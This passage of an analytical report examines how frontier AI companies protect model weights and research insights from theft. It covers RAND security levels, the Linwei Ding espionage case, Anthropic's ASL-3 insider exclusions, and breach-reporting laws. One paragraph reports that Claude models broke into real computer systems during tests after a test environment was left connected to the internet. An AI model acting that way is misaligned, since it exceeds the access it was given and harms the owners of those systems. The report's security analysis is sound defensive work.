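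The design still has openings, because training data and software have to come in from outside and some of it may be malicious. The standard requires the company to hold all of it in a separate area for screening, but by its own account the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. A malicious package could therefore still get in, though the outbound speed limit would slow any attempt to send the weights out.

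Thiergart and colleagues list other doubts themselves. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and is not allowed direct network connections to other enclaves. If a company needs several data centres to train a model, these rules could make training impractical or require someone to carry storage media between the sites every day. The speed limit also works only while models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. According to the standard, companies will need other controls if that changes.

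Compared with this standard, Anthropic's prototype covers only part of the problem. It leaves out physical security, which the standard describes as the foundation of all its other protections. The standard's target of 2028 or 2029 is fairly consistent, however, with Anthropic's view in May 2026 that isolated networks were unlikely to be feasible within one to two years. The standard is fourth-grade evidence because it sets requirements that no company is publicly known to have met.

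### Two thousand pages from Google

Even if all these controls worked, they would protect only the weights, and an employee can take much else. Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, used a company laptop to copy confidential files about the infrastructure on which Google trains and runs AI models. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, court records show that Ding removed more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said the material went to a personal Google Cloud account. Ding was still working at Google in December 2023, eight months after that period.

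Prosecutors said Ding wanted to build a start-up in China. After an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury reached its verdict on 29 January 2026 after three hours.

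Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each trade secret count up to 10. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, and will spend two years under supervision after prison.

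Ding was an insider, but an intruder who took over his laptop could have opened the same files. The record of the case is also strong, because both sides could contest the evidence before a jury.

A bandwidth limit would not have stopped Ding. If a page holds about 3,000 characters, 2,000 pages of plain text come to 6 megabytes, which take 48 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. Diagrams would make the files larger, but Ding had about a year, so he could send fewer than six pages a day. An engineer might easily send that much data for ordinary reasons, so Google would have had to notice which files were leaving and where they were going.

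### Secrets that fit in a few lines

Some valuable secrets would fill far fewer than 2,000 pages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who stole the latest techniques could save years of work.

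Weights are hard to move because they are large, but algorithmic insights have no such "size defense". Under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a terabyte would take nearly three centuries to send, but a hundred lines of code, at about 5 kilobytes, could be sent in 45 seconds. Insights may also leak without a network. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

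A company cannot easily keep its research insights off employees' machines. Researchers share them in code, chat messages, documents and slides, any of which can leave a copy on a laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that RAND's rule about storing weights only on servers removes whole categories of attack through employee devices. They think completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and may be impossible. An intruder on a researcher's laptop may therefore find the company's best ideas even if the weights are out of reach.

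AI tools add another way for ideas to spread. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal a restricted technique to an employee without permission to see it, or to an intruder using that employee's account.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, while one who steals a training method still needs data, engineers and a great deal of computing power. But for a country or company that has all of these, the method may be worth more than the weights, because it can improve every model they later train.

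The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person and each laptop holds only part of it. RAND also sets five levels for this. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal labels for secret material, software that monitors for leaks, and controls on copying text and screen capture. At the fourth, the operating system separates the compartments, so even an administrator of one can't read another.

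At RAND's fifth level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on protected ideas remotely. The list for that level also includes living quarters on site.

These recommendations rest on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, and the study does not report tests of the controls against real intruders. The experts agreed that compartmentalisation is essential for protecting insights. They largely agreed that the strictest measures would be very costly, but disagreed about whether protecting the insights justifies that cost. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments are designed to prevent. Thiergart argued in 2025 that compartmentalisation as extreme as in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

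## What AI developers say they have in place and who checks it

AI companies largely decide for themselves which of these controls to adopt, and outsiders learn about them mainly from what the companies publish. Anthropic's published list of controls is detailed enough to compare with the breaches at other companies, but outsiders can check very little of it.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, lists ten controls that protect model weights. They include hardware security keys, allowlisting, a second person's approval and limits on outbound data. Four others would matter if an intruder had an employee's credentials:

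- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights. LastPass had no such rule for its employees' vaults.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid.
- Cloud storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control.

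The network rule would probably have blocked CircleCI's intruder, who used a copied session from another location. The rule, like a device-bound session, does much less against an intruder who works through the employee's own laptop. Such an intruder can also wait for the hourly login.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort to tighten its defences further, which began in April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had met them by early summer.

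One result was that fewer people and programs had standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. This is the right thing to reduce, given how much the intruders at CircleCI and Okta gained from standing access. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts remain, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was.

Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Presumably at least some clusters had allowed outbound traffic by default before this change, which came almost a year after the ASL-3 standard took effect.

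### Four developers compared

OpenAI, Google and xAI have described their controls in different ways. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said that access to the storage holding its research models' weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research environment could send data only to a list of allowed internet addresses. OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 incidents added details about software packages and signing.

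Google has published far more about its general infrastructure than about Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends a RAND security level for each of several dangerous capabilities, including SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers.

In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI claimed that its security was good enough to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Readers cannot judge this claim without knowing which controls it relies on.

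| Developer | In place | Planned | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowlisting and approved devices; hardware keys; secure build pipeline; second approval for weights; limits on outbound data | A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027; central records of AI development by January 2027 | The limit on outbound data; the number of accounts with standing access; the SLSA level of its builds |
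| OpenAI | More than one approval for research weights; outbound traffic only to listed addresses (both as of 2024) | Minimum age for packages and provenance checks (rollout under way in May 2026) | How many employee machines had the new package settings in May 2026 |
| Google | Hardware keys; checks on software before it runs; second approval for sensitive services | SL4, as a recommendation, for models that can automate AI research | What replaces human review for fast-changing machine learning code |
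| xAI | Security that it calls sufficient against motivated non-state attackers | Not stated | The controls behind that claim |

The last column lists gaps in these documents, and a company may well have controls that it doesn't describe. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, such as the exact limit on outbound data, which a thief could plan around. But publishing the number of people with standing access would help an attacker much less, and everyone else would learn a great deal from it.

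The planned measures are also easier to abandon than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced it in February, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic calls its own dated goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress publicly.

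In its roadmap, Anthropic says it will keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. This is probably the only promise about security that a company can honestly make. A successful theft therefore wouldn't by itself show that Anthropic had broken its word.

### Whom ASL-3 leaves out

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the ASL-3 Security Standard should stop attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It also covers state programmes that use broad methods and don't single out Anthropic. It excludes states that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

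Anthropic divides insiders into two kinds in a footnote:

- A *basic* insider has no access to systems that process model weights, either permanent or temporary. The standard covers this person.
- A *sophisticated* insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard does not cover this person.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to an insider's access, not their skill. A new researcher who is allowed to request the weights for an afternoon counts as a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic one.

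The exclusion was much narrower until 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated the standard. Until then, according to the policy's change log, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic says it excludes the strongest outside attackers because the model shouldn't add much to the harm they can already do. This is reasonable for a state that has its own weapons scientists. The argument is much weaker for insiders, because a disgruntled employee could post the weights online, where any terrorist group could download them.

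### Malware on an insider's laptop

ASL-3 covers outside attackers such as criminal gangs but excludes sophisticated insiders. If a gang infects the laptop of a researcher who is entitled to request the weights, the attack involves both.

The text mostly supports treating this attack as covered. The exclusion concerns the risk "from an insider", and here the risk comes from the gang. The February report lists excluded insiders among "threat actors", which suggests that the exclusion depends on who is attacking. Anthropic also names the compromise of employee devices as one of its six attack vectors, and several of the ten controls make sense only against outsiders with stolen access. If the exclusion removed every attack through an excluded insider's machine, the standard would barely cover the machines that matter most.

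Whether the standard covers malware on an employee's laptop also depends on who sent it. The 2025 policy excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and it gives "insider compromise" as an example. The standard therefore covers malware sent by a gang but not the same malware sent by an intelligence service that chose Anthropic as its target. At least under the 2025 text, it would still cover an attack by a state that infected the laptop through a malicious package aimed at everyone. The February report makes this less clear by describing the programme as protection against "most non-state attackers".

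This boundary would exclude Storm-0558 and the North Korean groups behind the 3CX and Bybit attacks if they singled out Anthropic, even though their breaches are among the most instructive on record.

It is also hard to build defences that separate outside attackers from insiders because, as RAND noted, an intruder on a trusted machine looks like an insider. If Anthropic's controls can't stop a researcher who misuses their own access, they will have trouble stopping a gang that acts through the researcher's laptop. It helps that the gang may behave oddly, can't physically touch the security key and doesn't know what the researcher's colleagues expect. ASL-3 does promise protection against this attack, but that protection is likely to be weaker than against someone who starts with no access.

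### Habryka's argument about cloud providers

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. The argument concerns the companies that host Claude, and it has four steps:

1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
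2. Claude's weights run in many ordinary data centres that belong to those three companies.
3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of them could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that much physical access could extract the weights without great difficulty.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they had a strong motive.

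Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Clinton couldn't discuss particular partners.

Another Anthropic employee argued that the scenario was out of scope because "insiders" could include people at partner companies. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

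The employee then clarified that the scope did include people at partners who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against these people, but didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy separately requires Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment meet the standard. After the clarification, the disagreement was mostly about whether the protections work. One commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. Habryka replied that someone with unlimited access to the hardware has many other ways to get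 in.

The draft SL5 standard reports gaps in confidential computing, especially against physical attacks. These gaps make the fourth step plausible but don't prove it for any particular data centre. Anthropic may also come to depend less on partners. In October 2026, it added goals for physical security as it builds more data centres of its own.

### What outsiders can check

Certificates are the easiest evidence to obtain, but they show fairly little. A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether the controls a company describes worked over several months. ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for managing information security and AI systems, respectively. The February report says only that Anthropic has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with these frameworks and extended it to cover weights. An auditor could confirm that a company reviews its access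 lists every quarter without learning whether a skilled intruder on a researcher's laptop could reach the weights.

Penetration tests, in which hired experts attack the company's systems, would give a more direct answer. The 2025 policy called for regular tests by independent, well-known experts and an audit of a sample of controls. But it required Anthropic to share the findings only with its own management. It also promised a yearly outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures, but said this review would not cover "substantive outcomes".

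Even a short public summary would be third-grade evidence for several controls at once if it reported that testers began with full control of a researcher's laptop, spent a month trying to reach the weights and never did. The testing milestone Anthropic announced in October 2026 concerned its filters against biological weapons questions, not its networks.

Outside reviewers have seen some of what Anthropic redacts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR, an independent evaluator, read five passages missing from the public version of the February report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. That review covered the automation of research, not the security of weights. Anthropic also redacted part of its description of two-party control, citing public safety. A reviewer could read that passage, but that would be a weaker check than testing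 the control.

Anthropic published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Among the measures for restraining the company's own models, it includes a short section on weight security. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

Accidents sometimes show outsiders more about a company's security than its reports do. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. thezvi points out that the company noticed only when it reviewed old tests after events at OpenAI. Anthropic replies that the environment belonged to an outside company and that its own internal security was not a factor, but it accepts that its monitoring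 had missed such tests. These cases are only weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights, but they show that a company can monitor its main systems closely and still overlook a place where its models run.

The security reviews that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 are the closest thing to an outside assessment. Anthropic's objection that RAND lacked inside access is fair, but only Anthropic can grant that access.

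### When a company has to report a breach

A hacked laptop would rarely trigger the new AI laws by itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to weights or their theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a compromised laptop alone would not count, nor would the theft of an entire model if no one had been hurt.

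New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Lawmakers amended it to bring it closer to California's law, so a laptop compromise that harmed nobody is very unlikely to count as a critical safety incident there either.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and broadly resembles the other two laws, so a compromised laptop alone probably wouldn't count under it either. More usefully for weight security, it requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors test the controls or only read descriptions of them.

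**European Union.** The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed it. Signatories must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. The Code explicitly counts the theft of weights as such a breach, even if no one is hurt. An infected laptop would count only if the breach was serious enough, and it is debatable whether the two infected machines at OpenAI in May 2026 would qualify.

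In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US law that would close the gap in California's definition. Developers would have to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if no one was injured. They would also have to test their defences regularly, including against insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of problems they found and whether they had fixed them. The agency could ask for detailed security documents and keep them confidential, which would deal with much of the secrecy problem by letting someone outside the company read them. Developers would still not have to report a compromised laptop unless the intruder copied or maliciously altered the weights.

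All of these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, which can be months after the break-in, as at LastPass. For weights, a 72-hour deadline matters much less than how soon the company notices. It would be more useful for regulators to hear about near misses, such as an intruder reaching a researcher's laptop and trying to request the weights. Those reports would provide the first-grade evidence that is now scarce.

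### Six weeks for security

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training that produces a model's initial weights. He said the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

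The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The postponement is probably this short partly because research continues during the delay.

This estimate is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI progress, but it doesn't measure the benefit to security. If engineers use the six weeks to remove standing access or close an unguarded exit, the improvement will last after training resumes. The delay and the move of 150 engineers earlier in the year show that Anthropic will give up some speed for security, which a written goal can't show. Whether the delay makes the weights harder to steal depends on what the company finishes by January, and its main deadline for hardening its systems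 isn't until July.
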